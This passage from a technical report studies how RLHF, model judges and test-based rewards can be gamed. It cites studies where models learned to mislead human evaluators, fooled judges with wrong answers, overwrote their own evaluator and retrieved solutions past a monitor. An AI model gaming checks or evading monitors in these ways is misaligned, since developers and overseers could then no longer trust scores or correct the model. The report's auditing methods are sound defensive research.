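One of its methods makes the division less clear, because a language model can edit the tests or the submitted program to work together when a correct solution uses different function names from the reference. This avoids the unfair failures that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, but a careless edit could also remove a check that a wrong solution would have failed. An evaluator can guard against this by running the edited tests on a solution already known to be wrong.

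Lu, Pan and colleagues claim far fewer grading errors than in other benchmarks, but Cognition keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't easily check. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 100 hardest tasks, at 34.3%. By October, LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on a revised version, though the revision may account for some of the increase. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

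Evaluators also have to calibrate the judge on answers whose quality they already know. For each FrontierCode task, the author writes four solutions meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100%. If the weakest solution scores higher than the best one, something is wrong with the criteria or the judge. But the same person chose the criteria and wrote the solutions, so good results show only that the grading matches that person's taste.

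Past decisions by several maintainers would be a more independent check. An evaluator could collect patches that work equally well, some merged and some refused for poor quality, and see whether the judge scores the merged ones higher. The refused patches are needed because a judge that approved everything would agree with every decision to merge. A second maintainer should also review the same patches. If the two maintainers agree on only 70% of them, a judge that agrees with one of them 70% of the time may be about as good as a human reviewer.

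## Hidden tests as an independent check on training

When people or a model judge supply the reward during training, the score can rise because the model's answers are better or only because they are more convincing. Hidden tests can distinguish these cases, provided that nobody used those tests in training.

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of a model's programs before training and 80% afterwards. If the share that passes the hidden tests has risen from 40% to 60%, the model has probably improved. If that share is still 40%, the judge must now be accepting at least 40 wrong programs out of every 100 the model writes.

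### What human evaluators accepted after training

An early experiment of this kind used people as the judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, a reward model learns to predict which answers people will approve, and training then adjusts a language model to earn higher predicted approval. The researchers compared answers from before and after training on two tasks:

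- In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model writes a Python program. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average.
- In QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, the model picks one of two answers and argues for it. Three to five readers with no time limit had settled the correct answer.

The evaluators had much less time. Ten students who knew Python spent up to ten minutes on each program and could write and run their own tests. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each QuALITY answer. None of them knew whether the model had produced an answer before or after training. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers they accepted on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

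| Task | Reward in training | Before | After | Change in overall approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | Passing two easy tests | 29.6 | 47.9 | +14.3 |
| QuALITY | Reward model trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0 | 65.1 | +6.0 |
| QuALITY | Reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 | +9.4 |

The rate at which wrong answers were accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points on APPS and by up to 24.1 points on QuALITY, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. Without the full tests and the reference answers, the higher approval would have looked like an improvement in accuracy.

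Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming. Evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. The trained model became good at passing simple tests. On one problem, it wrote a wrong program that passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The earlier version's program was also wrong but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions.

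When the researchers used full correctness as the reward instead, the model did get better at the tasks, and its wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests the flawed rewards caused the problem. The programming result is less certain than the size of the change suggests, because it comes from ten evaluators and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

The QuALITY result has a more serious problem. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the training code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can earn more reward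 only by arguing more persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two QuALITY settings with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but it was close to chance when they shortened the passages again and kept the other two changes. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows how persuasive the repaired model's remaining errors would have been.

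In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues point out that popular training software often shortens inputs, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it. The critics found a milder version of the issue on APPS, where the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

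The reference answers showed that the original model hadn't improved and that the repaired one had. But Chandna and colleagues had to read the code to learn why the original model had failed, so a lack of improvement on a hidden check is a reason to inspect the training setup before blaming the judge.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

Developers can save money by letting a model grade its own answers during training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems that each have one number as the answer. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and went as follows:

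1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. The same model grades each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct one. A grade of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance.
3. Zhou pairs an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question, and training makes the model more likely to write the first and less likely to write the second.
4. The cycle repeats with the updated model.
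5. The model answers 1,319 test questions. The judge grades these answers, and a program separately compares the final numbers with the reference answers.

The reference answers to the test questions never appear in a prompt and never affect the reward. Zhou calls them a hidden anchor.

Over three runs, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to an average of 93.8%. Accuracy was 20.9% before training and 20.2% after it. The judge–truth gap (the share accepted minus the share correct) grew from 50.7 points to 73.5, so most of it existed before training.

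The pass-rate formula from the start of this report shows how much accuracy would have had to improve to produce the same rise in acceptance. Before training, the judge accepted 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones. If those rates had stayed the same, each extra point of accuracy would have raised acceptance by only 0.31 points. Accuracy would have had to climb from 21% to about 92% to raise acceptance by 22 points.

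The judge and the model under training were the same model, so training might have made the judge more lenient rather than the answers more convincing. To test this, Zhou had a copy of the original judge grade answers from before and after training on a subset of 128 questions. The copy accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

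Zhou also ran a control that kept the same questions and training method but rewarded answers that matched the correct number. The judge–truth gap moved by less than a point, so the training method doesn't by itself inflate a judge's approval. Even with this reward, though, the model learned very little, with accuracy rising by about three points.

### How large the gap can get

The size of the gap depends on how often the model is wrong. Subtracting the true accuracy a from both sides of the pass-rate formula gives

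p − a = (1 − a)f − ar

where p is the share accepted, and f and r are the judge's false-accept and false-reject rates. Since f can't exceed 1 and r can't be less than 0, the right-hand side can't exceed 1 − a. The same limit follows from the fact that a judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers. At an accuracy of 20%, the gap can reach 80 points, but at 90% it can't be more than 10.

Zhou compared this limit with the gaps after training in several settings. The table gives percentages for accuracy and percentage points for the gaps.

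| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning switched off | 20.9 | 79.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning switched off | 32.0 | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, harder variants of GSM8K, reasoning on | 83.6 | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3 | 10.7 | −4.1 |

Zhou switched off the model's reasoning in the main experiment to keep accuracy low, and the gap nearly disappeared where accuracy was high. The very large gaps therefore don't describe how these models normally perform on school maths. They are more relevant to tasks a model can rarely do, which are often the ones its developer most wants to improve.

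The gap can be small even when the judge misses many errors. With reasoning on, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but the gap was small because only about one answer in six was wrong. An audit should therefore report the false-accept rate along with the gap.

### Why adding more judges didn't help

A different judge might reject wrong answers that the first accepted. Zhou gave the answers from before and after training to several judges not used in training. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

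| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

All the judges became easier to fool, but Llama's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by only nine points, so some of what training added probably appealed to Qwen models in particular. Requiring three judges to agree helped surprisingly little. After training, all three accepted 55% of the wrong answers, barely less than Llama did alone. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have accepted 0.906 × 0.918 × 0.568, or 47%. Averaged over all three runs, the share accepted by all three judges was 65%.

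Rewarding the model only when the three judges agreed raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73% on the smaller set of questions. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't used in that training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. Accuracy didn't change. A separate judge is therefore a poor substitute for a hidden check, because different judges may accept the same wrong answers for the same reasons.

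Zhou found the same pattern in programming without training anything. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest-style programming tasks, then judged them and picked one. Hidden unit tests determined which programs worked. The judge–truth gap was 20 points with one program per problem and 58.8 points when the judge could pick from all 16. The share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%, so the gap widened because the judge rated its choices higher.

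The judge's instructions mattered as much as its size here. When Llama 3.1 8B judged the same programs, the gap was −11 points under a strict prompt and 72 points under a lenient one.

### Judges that are separate from the model

Most developers who use a model judge would probably choose one larger than the model they are training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K against judges from four model families, in 12 combinations. The judges did not change during training. The table shows some of the results, in percent, on 200 test questions at the start of training and after 150 steps.

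| Model | Source of reward | Accuracy | Answers accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B judge | 33 → 2 | 62 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B judge | 33 → 25 | 57 → 91 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B judge | 33 → 33 | 47 → 58 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B judge | 61 → 61 | 66 → 78 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Correct answers | 61 → 65 | No judge |

Larger judges were harder to fool than smaller ones from the same family. Family also mattered, since judges with seven or eight billion parameters differed widely in how easily they were fooled. The best of these kept accuracy from falling but didn't detectably raise it.

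The OLMo result also corrects Zhou's account of the bound. Zhou assumed that accuracy stays the same during training and used the starting accuracy to predict the largest possible gap, which would be 67 points for a model that starts at 33%. In the OLMo result, accuracy fell to 2% while the judge accepted nearly everything, so the gap reached about 98 points. The bound still holds when calculated from the current accuracy, but the starting accuracy doesn't limit how large the gap can become.

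Wang's control runs, which used correct answers as the reward, show how easy it is to misread a flat result. The larger model gained 5.4 points on a set of 500 questions (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of progress under the judges was probably due to the judges themselves. The smaller model showed no detectable gain even in the control run, so its failure to improve under a good judge may only mean that 150 steps of this training couldn't raise its score much.

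Zhou's and Wang's are both single-author studies that used mostly one maths dataset and small models, so they don't establish how a much larger model would behave. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, carried out Wang's computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction. The two studies found the same pattern with different training methods and kinds of judge, which makes a simple programming error an unlikely explanation.

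### Making the judge answer first

In Wang's study, one wrong answer that fooled a judge was to a question about how many pictures three children drew in total. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted it. The judge would have been much more likely to notice the error if it had added up the numbers before looking at the model's total.

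Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the answer if in doubt. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers on the 128-question set. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and accepted the model's answer only if they matched. The false-accept rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the model's answer.

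The reason is that a wrong answer can now pass only if the judge makes exactly the same mistake. Let s be the share of these questions that the judge solves correctly on its own. It gets the rest wrong, and only some of those errors will match the model's, so

f ≤ 1 − s

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems by itself, so its false-accept rate would be at most about 7% if its answers were independent of the model's. The rate was 71.9% under the earlier instruction, so the judge must have let the answer it was shown influence its supposedly independent solution.

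The method also remained reliable as a training reward. In a version where the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three training runs. Accuracy stayed flat in these runs too, so the better reward prevented the inflated approval but did not make the model more capable.

The main limitation is that the judge has to be able to solve the problem. In Zhou's experiment, the judge solved 93% of the questions because it could reason at length, while the same model with its reasoning switched off solved about 20%. A developer working at the limit of what any model can do has no such judge. In the programming experiment, committing to a solution first reduced the gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points for Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 58.8 to 63.7 points for the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B. The method also needs answers that a program can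 compare, so it doesn't suit essays, since two good essays on the same topic won't match.

### Running the audit on a real training run

Zhou's comparison can be turned into a routine that a developer repeats throughout training:

1. Before training starts, set aside questions with checkable answers and keep them out of every prompt and reward.
2. Save copies of the model at regular intervals. These copies are called checkpoints.
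3. Have every checkpoint answer the hidden questions under identical settings.
4. Score the answers with an unchanged copy of the judge, and separately with the tests or reference answers.
5. Calculate the share accepted, the share correct and the judge's two error rates at each checkpoint, then compare how they change.

The hidden questions should come from a different source than the training questions. Zhou describes the hidden anchor as "cross-source", but its questions are GSM8K's own test set. They don't overlap with the training questions but share their style, so a model that had learned only to handle GSM8K's phrasing would still appear to improve. Public questions may also be in the original model's training data. This affects a trend less than a single score, because memorised answers raise accuracy at every checkpoint, though they leave less room for improvement.

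The settings in step 3 can change the conclusion. After 50 steps of training against the 3B judge, Wang's larger model was 23 points more accurate when it chose its words with some randomness. When it always chose the most likely word, the gain was only 3.5 points, which could be noise. The model had learned to give its preferred answers more consistently, and most of those answers were no better than before. That consistency helps anyone who samples only one answer, but a developer who measured accuracy only with random sampling would mistake it for a large gain in ability. The same thing happened when the reward was based on correct answers.

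Someone should also read a sample of the answers that the judge accepts and the hidden check rejects. During Wang's training, some models stopped marking their final answer in the expected way, which made it harder for the check to find. In a sample of 300 answers that the judge accepted and the check rejected, the check was wrong about 5.7%. That is too few to explain the results, but a larger change in format could make a model look less accurate just as the judge began accepting more of its answers.

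A gap between visible and hidden test results can't by itself distinguish reward hacking from accidental bugs, as *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of models trained on coding tests, points out. Reading a model's output helps to tell them apart.

### How many hidden questions an audit needs

With too few questions, the audit may miss a real improvement. At 20% accuracy on 1,319 questions, the standard error is

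√(0.20 × 0.80 / 1319) = 0.011

or about 1.1 percentage points. The difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 1.6 points if their errors are independent. Zhou's model lost 0.7 points of accuracy, so the 95% interval for the change in a single run would be roughly −3.8 to +2.4 points. This rules out a large improvement but not a small one. The judge's acceptance rose by 22 points, about 16 times its standard error.

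With only 128 questions, the standard error at the same accuracy is 3.5 points, and the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is about 5 points. A developer could therefore easily miss a real 5-point gain and wrongly conclude that the model had only become more persuasive.

Adding test questions doesn't show how much training runs differ. Zhou repeated the experiment in five runs that differed only in their random seed, with Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge. Acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no detectable change in accuracy, and didn't rise in the other two. An audit that finds no problem in one run is therefore weak evidence that the next run will have none.

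### When there is no exact answer to hide

Many developers use a model judge because their task has no tests or reference answers. They can still compare the judge's scores with those of a stronger judge, or a panel of judges, that isn't used in training.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for medical and scientific questions, where the judge checks each answer against a list of criteria. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of two training judges, agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time. The scores it gave rose sharply during training, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, was harder to exploit but still gave credit that the panel did not.

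The decline can be much steeper with very small judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), all the models trained against judges with 1.7 billion parameters eventually earned very high rewards. But when a much larger judge scored the same models, the scores fell very low for those trained against judges that didn't reason before grading. Models trained against judges that did reason were better at first, but they also got worse as training continued.

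Disagreement between the two judges is useful evidence that something has gone wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that all is well, since Zhou's 14B judge was fooled by answers that had never been optimized to score well with it. A developer can strengthen the comparison by including some tasks with exact answers, even if they aren't the tasks that matter most.

Google DeepMind has studied this problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton (2026) report that a model trained against a judge learns to fool it into giving high rewards by mistake, and that adding a debate opponent reduces this. In the full paper's sample debates, one player proposes a solution, another criticises it and the first replies before the judge decides. According to Wang, the judge in that study was weaker than the model it graded, and weakening it further made the model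 learn to fool it sooner. The study examines a training method and doesn't show how often companies audit the models they sell in this way.

### How reuse wears out a hidden check

A hidden test stays independent only while nobody acts on its results. Picking the checkpoint with the best hidden score is the most tempting way to use them, and it inflates that score even if no hidden question ever enters training.

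Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints that all have a true accuracy of 20%, and measures each on 1,319 questions. Each score has a standard error of 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 22% on average, and the developer would announce a two-point gain that doesn't exist. In practice the effect is somewhat smaller, because the checkpoints answer the same questions and their errors are correlated.

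The noise in measured accuracy grows quickly as the number of questions falls. Wang measured accuracy 20 to 25 times per run on only 200 questions, where the standard error is more than three points. One run of the larger model against the 3B judge gained 8.5 points at its best checkpoint. Averaged over all four runs of that combination, the best gain at any step was 3 points, which is within the noise. Someone who did a single run and kept its best checkpoint might well have reported that training against this judge worked.

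The simplest remedy is to split the hidden questions in half before training, use one half to choose the checkpoint, and report that checkpoint's accuracy on the other. Selection then no longer inflates the result, but the standard error at 20% accuracy rises from 1.1 points to 1.6 because the reported score uses only 660 questions.

Choosing among checkpoints is a mild form of reuse, because picking one of 20 can pass at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits from the hidden answers to the final model, far less than training on those answers would. But the developer may also use the same questions to decide when to stop training, which judge prompt to keep and which failed runs to repeat. After several months of such decisions, the developer has fitted its whole training process to one set of questions, and a rising score on that set may no longer mean that the model is better at anything else.

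A developer who wants to keep making these decisions can use the first set for development and hold a second set in reserve. Ideally, people outside the training team keep the reserve questions and run them once, on the model the team has already chosen to release. If the result is disappointing and the team resumes training, it needs new questions for the next release.

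## When the tests themselves are the training reward

Developers can use hidden tests to audit training because those tests play no part in it. They also use other tests to supply the training reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a task, a checker passes or fails the attempt, and training makes attempts like the passing ones more likely. This costs much less than having people judge the attempts, and a persuasive explanation can't earn a reward for a wrong program. But the checker's mistakes affect what the model learns as well as how it scores.

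### One training step with eight programs

Developers often run RLVR with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several programs for the same task, the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and GRPO compares each reward with the others in the group. In the form that *Checking the Checkers* gives, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the advantage of program i is

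Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where rᵢ is its reward. A positive advantage makes the program more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight programs and three pass. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or 0.484. Each passing program gets a normalized reward of 0.625/0.484 = +1.29, and each failing one gets −0.375/0.484 = −0.77.

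Suppose one of the three passing programs is wrong. The table compares the group's results under these tests with its results under a perfect checker, which would pass only the other two.

| Program | Advantage with the false accept | Advantage with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the two correct programs | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| The wrong program that passed | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| Each of the other five wrong programs | −0.77 | −0.58 |

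When a wrong program passes the tests, training reinforces it as strongly as the correct ones. Training also reinforces the correct programs less, because passing is then less unusual in the group. If every program that passes is wrong, training reinforces only wrong code.

When all eight programs pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. A checker that accepts every program therefore provides no training signal, even though the training reward is at its maximum.

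The pass rate on the training suite can rise because the model writes more correct programs or because it writes more incorrect programs that the suite accepts. Both earn the same reward, so the pass rate is no longer an independent measure of the model's ability.

### Errors that average out and errors that repeat

Some checker errors are random, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the program is correct. A correct program then earns 1 − r on average and a wrong one earns f, where r is the false-reject rate and f is the false-accept rate. The difference is 1 − f − r, which is also the factor that shrinks the gaps between models on a benchmark. When it is positive, the theory reviewed in *Checking the Checkers* predicts that learning still goes in the right direction, but more slowly. At zero the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero training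 favours wrong programs.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* tested this by training Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on the Python exercises in MBPP and flipping some of the test results. In the main experiment, a flip reversed every result in a group, which turned each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At 20% noise, the average training signal is still 60% as strong as without noise. The trained model's score on separate validation tasks stayed within one point of the noise-free result at noise rates up to 20%, although the 95% interval at 20% allows a loss of 2.9 points. At 30% noise, the score was about two points below the noise-free result. The work claims no general threshold, although later papers cite it as showing that RLVR tolerates up to 15% noise.

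The tolerance for noise also depends on which results flip together. Flipping the results of 10% of individual programs lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, whereas flipping 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. Tolerance varies by model too. In a study that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, Qwen2.5-7B trained with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed.

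The flipping experiments drew new errors each time the model attempted a task, so no particular wrong program was sure to pass. A weak test suite, by contrast, accepts the same wrong program every time.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted repeating errors in a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker wrongly rejected a common answer format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. False accepts were more harmful. One version of the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any containing "python". According to *Checking the Checkers*, accuracy levelled off at 64.3% with "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker.

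The two words had different effects because the model could open with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic, but to include "python", it learned to write a short program and invent the program's output. For the sum above, it reported −33.054 instead of 79.637. Egashira and colleagues found that the overall error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes, since a checker with very few false accepts at first could still lead to a collapse.

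### The same model trained on weak and strong tests

Those errors were artificial. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a July 2026 experiment, tested the errors in a suite that people train on. Its author preregistered the study, fixing the main comparison and the margin for judging it before seeing the results.

The experiment trained two copies of a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 250 MBPP tasks. One was rewarded for passing MBPP's original tests, about 3 per task, and the other for passing the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task, which the EvalPlus project generated. The random seeds, training settings and computing budget were the same. Each version had five runs of 400 steps, with groups of eight programs. Both then attempted 292 unseen tasks, and their programs were graded with the extra tests.

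| What the experiment measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Additional training reward under the original tests | 8.37 points |
| Rewarded programs that failed the extra tests | 2,821 |
| Programs among these that an audit confirmed as wrong | 1,342 (47.57%) |
| Lead of the model trained on the extra tests, on unseen tasks | 0.20 points |

The first model did no better than the second on unseen tasks, and perhaps slightly worse, even though its training reward was eight points higher. The 90% interval for the second model's lead on those tasks runs from −0.42 to 0.74 points, well inside the preregistered margin of 1.5.

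The 47.57% figure comes from an audit of all 2,821 programs. Most of the other programs failed for reasons that don't make a program wrong, such as a faulty extra test. The first count was 68.84%, and it fell as the review identified more of these cases. Many of the programs come from the same few tasks, so the 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%. Even at the lower end, the original tests repeatedly rewarded programs with real bugs.

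This did so little damage because the untrained model already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs, and their share of the rewarded programs barely changed during training. Of the rewarded programs, 14.5% failed the extra tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The model also didn't settle on one trick. In the largest recurring leak, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different. A buggy program that passes the tests also gets no more reward than a correct one, so the reward doesn't favor bugs over correct code.

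The small difference on unseen tasks is only limited evidence that the weak tests did little harm, because neither model learned much. Each gained between 2.3 and 2.9 points on unseen MBPP tasks and less than 2 points on the others. A loss of 0.75 points, the upper limit of the preregistered test, would be roughly a third of the average gain. The experiment shows that the weak tests didn't ruin training, but it can't rule out that they reduced the gain by a fair amount.

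The training reward results were similar when the experiment was repeated with two slightly smaller models, a DeepSeek and a Llama. The audit confirmed that 45% and 63% of their suspect programs, respectively, were wrong. New 800-step runs with these two models showed no growth in false accepts, though the Llama test could easily have missed a modest rise. All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short functions, whereas a large coding agent that works for hours has far more opportunity to find a weakness and use it repeatedly.

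### When training on a faulty reward made the model worse

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) found damage within 150 training steps. The models had to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked an action. Each decision depended on some of ten facts, such as the user's role and the data's destination, and a program could calculate exactly which ones. The exact reward favoured explanations that cited the relevant facts and omitted the rest.

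The faulty reward scored an explanation only on whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. An explanation can always meet that standard by citing every fact, and the model learned to do this. In one late example, it cited eight facts when three were enough. In the first run, the faulty reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

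This training was shorter than the 400 steps in the MBPP experiment, so duration doesn't explain the difference. More likely, the difference arose because padding works on every question, whereas a buggy program that passes one MBPP task is useless on the next. Padding is also safer than a precise answer, which might leave out a necessary fact.

The size of the damage is uncertain. It averaged 0.218 in the original two runs, but only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten further runs with other software and settings. It was positive in all ten and more than two standard errors from zero in seven. The study used models of about four billion parameters. It scored explanations, so it doesn't measure how weak tests affect coding ability.

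Training on code can go badly wrong too, especially if the model can change its checker. In a study described in *Checking the Checkers*, the small model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated it. It ended up doing so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the tasks. A model that learns to hack its reward can also become misaligned more broadly, as MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2025 (cited in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*).

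### Why a gain on unseen tasks needs a control

A model can do better on unseen tasks after RLVR without having learned anything from the checker. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. With correct rewards, it rose by 29.1 points.

The random run is a useful control because it has the same questions and training procedure but no information about which answers are right. Without it, a developer might attribute all 29.1 points to the checker. Only the 7.7 points beyond the random run's gain are clear evidence that correct rewards helped, although the two effects may not simply add together.

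Researchers disagree about why training with random rewards produces gains. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, which limits how much each update can change the model. They argued that clipping favours habits the model already has, including the useful one of reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead found that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

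Contamination is another possible explanation. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem to complete. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed only 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the prompt format probably made the Qwen model's starting accuracy look too low, so some of its apparent improvement probably came from learning to handle the format. In the same study, random rewards did little for Llama or made it worse.

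The effect isn't limited to Qwen models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The reward carried no information in either case, so the difference must have come from the prompt. The paper's explanation is that the instruction brings out useful behaviour the model already has, which some random updates then reinforce. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

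The gains still have value to a user, who may not care whether a model learned a new skill or got better at using one it already had. But the difference matters to a developer deciding whether a better checker is worth the money. The MBPP experiment compared only two sets of tests and had no random-reward run, so it can't show how much of the two-point improvement came from either set.

### The Qwen team's case against a fixed reward

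Alibaba's Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve. A checker measures only part of what its designer wants, and stronger models are better at finding what it misses. Even without cheating, a fixed reward can stop being useful once the model passes nearly every time, because GRPO then has almost no differences in score to learn from. The team therefore wants developers to keep improving the checker as the model improves, and describes four kinds of reward it has tried.

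The first case uses ordinary unit tests to reward software repair. The team had already removed later commits from the repositories and blocked internet access for tasks that didn't need it, but in 4.3% of training runs, an agent still retrieved material containing the solution. Those runs passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall, so training would reinforce the retrieval.

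The team then added a monitor that read each agent's commands and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. Between rounds of training, an AI reviewer looked for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list. The table shows the percentage of tasks that passed the tests, calculated from the team's results, and the percentage that passed without the monitor flagging anything.

| Benchmark | All passes, no monitor in training | All passes, monitor in training | Unflagged passes, no monitor in training | Unflagged passes, monitor in training |
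|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8 | 65.7 | 36.5 | 65.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5 | 67.2 | 50.7 | 66.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0 | 50.4 | 33.4 | 50.3 |

Across the three benchmarks, training with the monitor lowered the ordinary pass rate by an average of 7.7 points and raised the rate of unflagged passes by 20.3 points. A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. That model's unflagged passes also fell sharply late in training, even though its overall pass rate could remain high.

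The team used the same monitor to train the model and to measure the result, which weakens the evidence. The trained model may have learned to avoid the patterns the monitor looks for without giving up every shortcut. The unmonitored model may also have been able to solve some of the flagged tasks without shortcuts, as Claude Opus 4.8 apparently was in Cursor's study. An independent reviewer with a different list of suspicious behaviours would give a better estimate of the improvement.

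For web pages, the Qwen team used a model that judges recordings of the page in use. A planner lists actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and a browser carries them out. Judges given only code and still images led the model being trained to write longer and longer code, but the interactive judge didn't. When the team used the interactive judge to select training examples for a Qwen model, the model's score on an internal human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

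The third reward comes from users. The team had a model label 535,737 rounds of conversation between the company's engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of the engineers' replies were negative and 3.5% were positive, since satisfied users usually move on to their next request. Training on these labels improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 points on one of them. This reward is closer to what users want than a test suite is, but it depends on how a model labels their replies.

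For long projects with loose specifications, an AI agent inspects the finished code and assesses it over several rounds. Training data selected by this agent gave better results than the same amount of randomly selected data. But random selection is easy to beat, so this is weak evidence that the agent would remain reliable if used directly as the reward.

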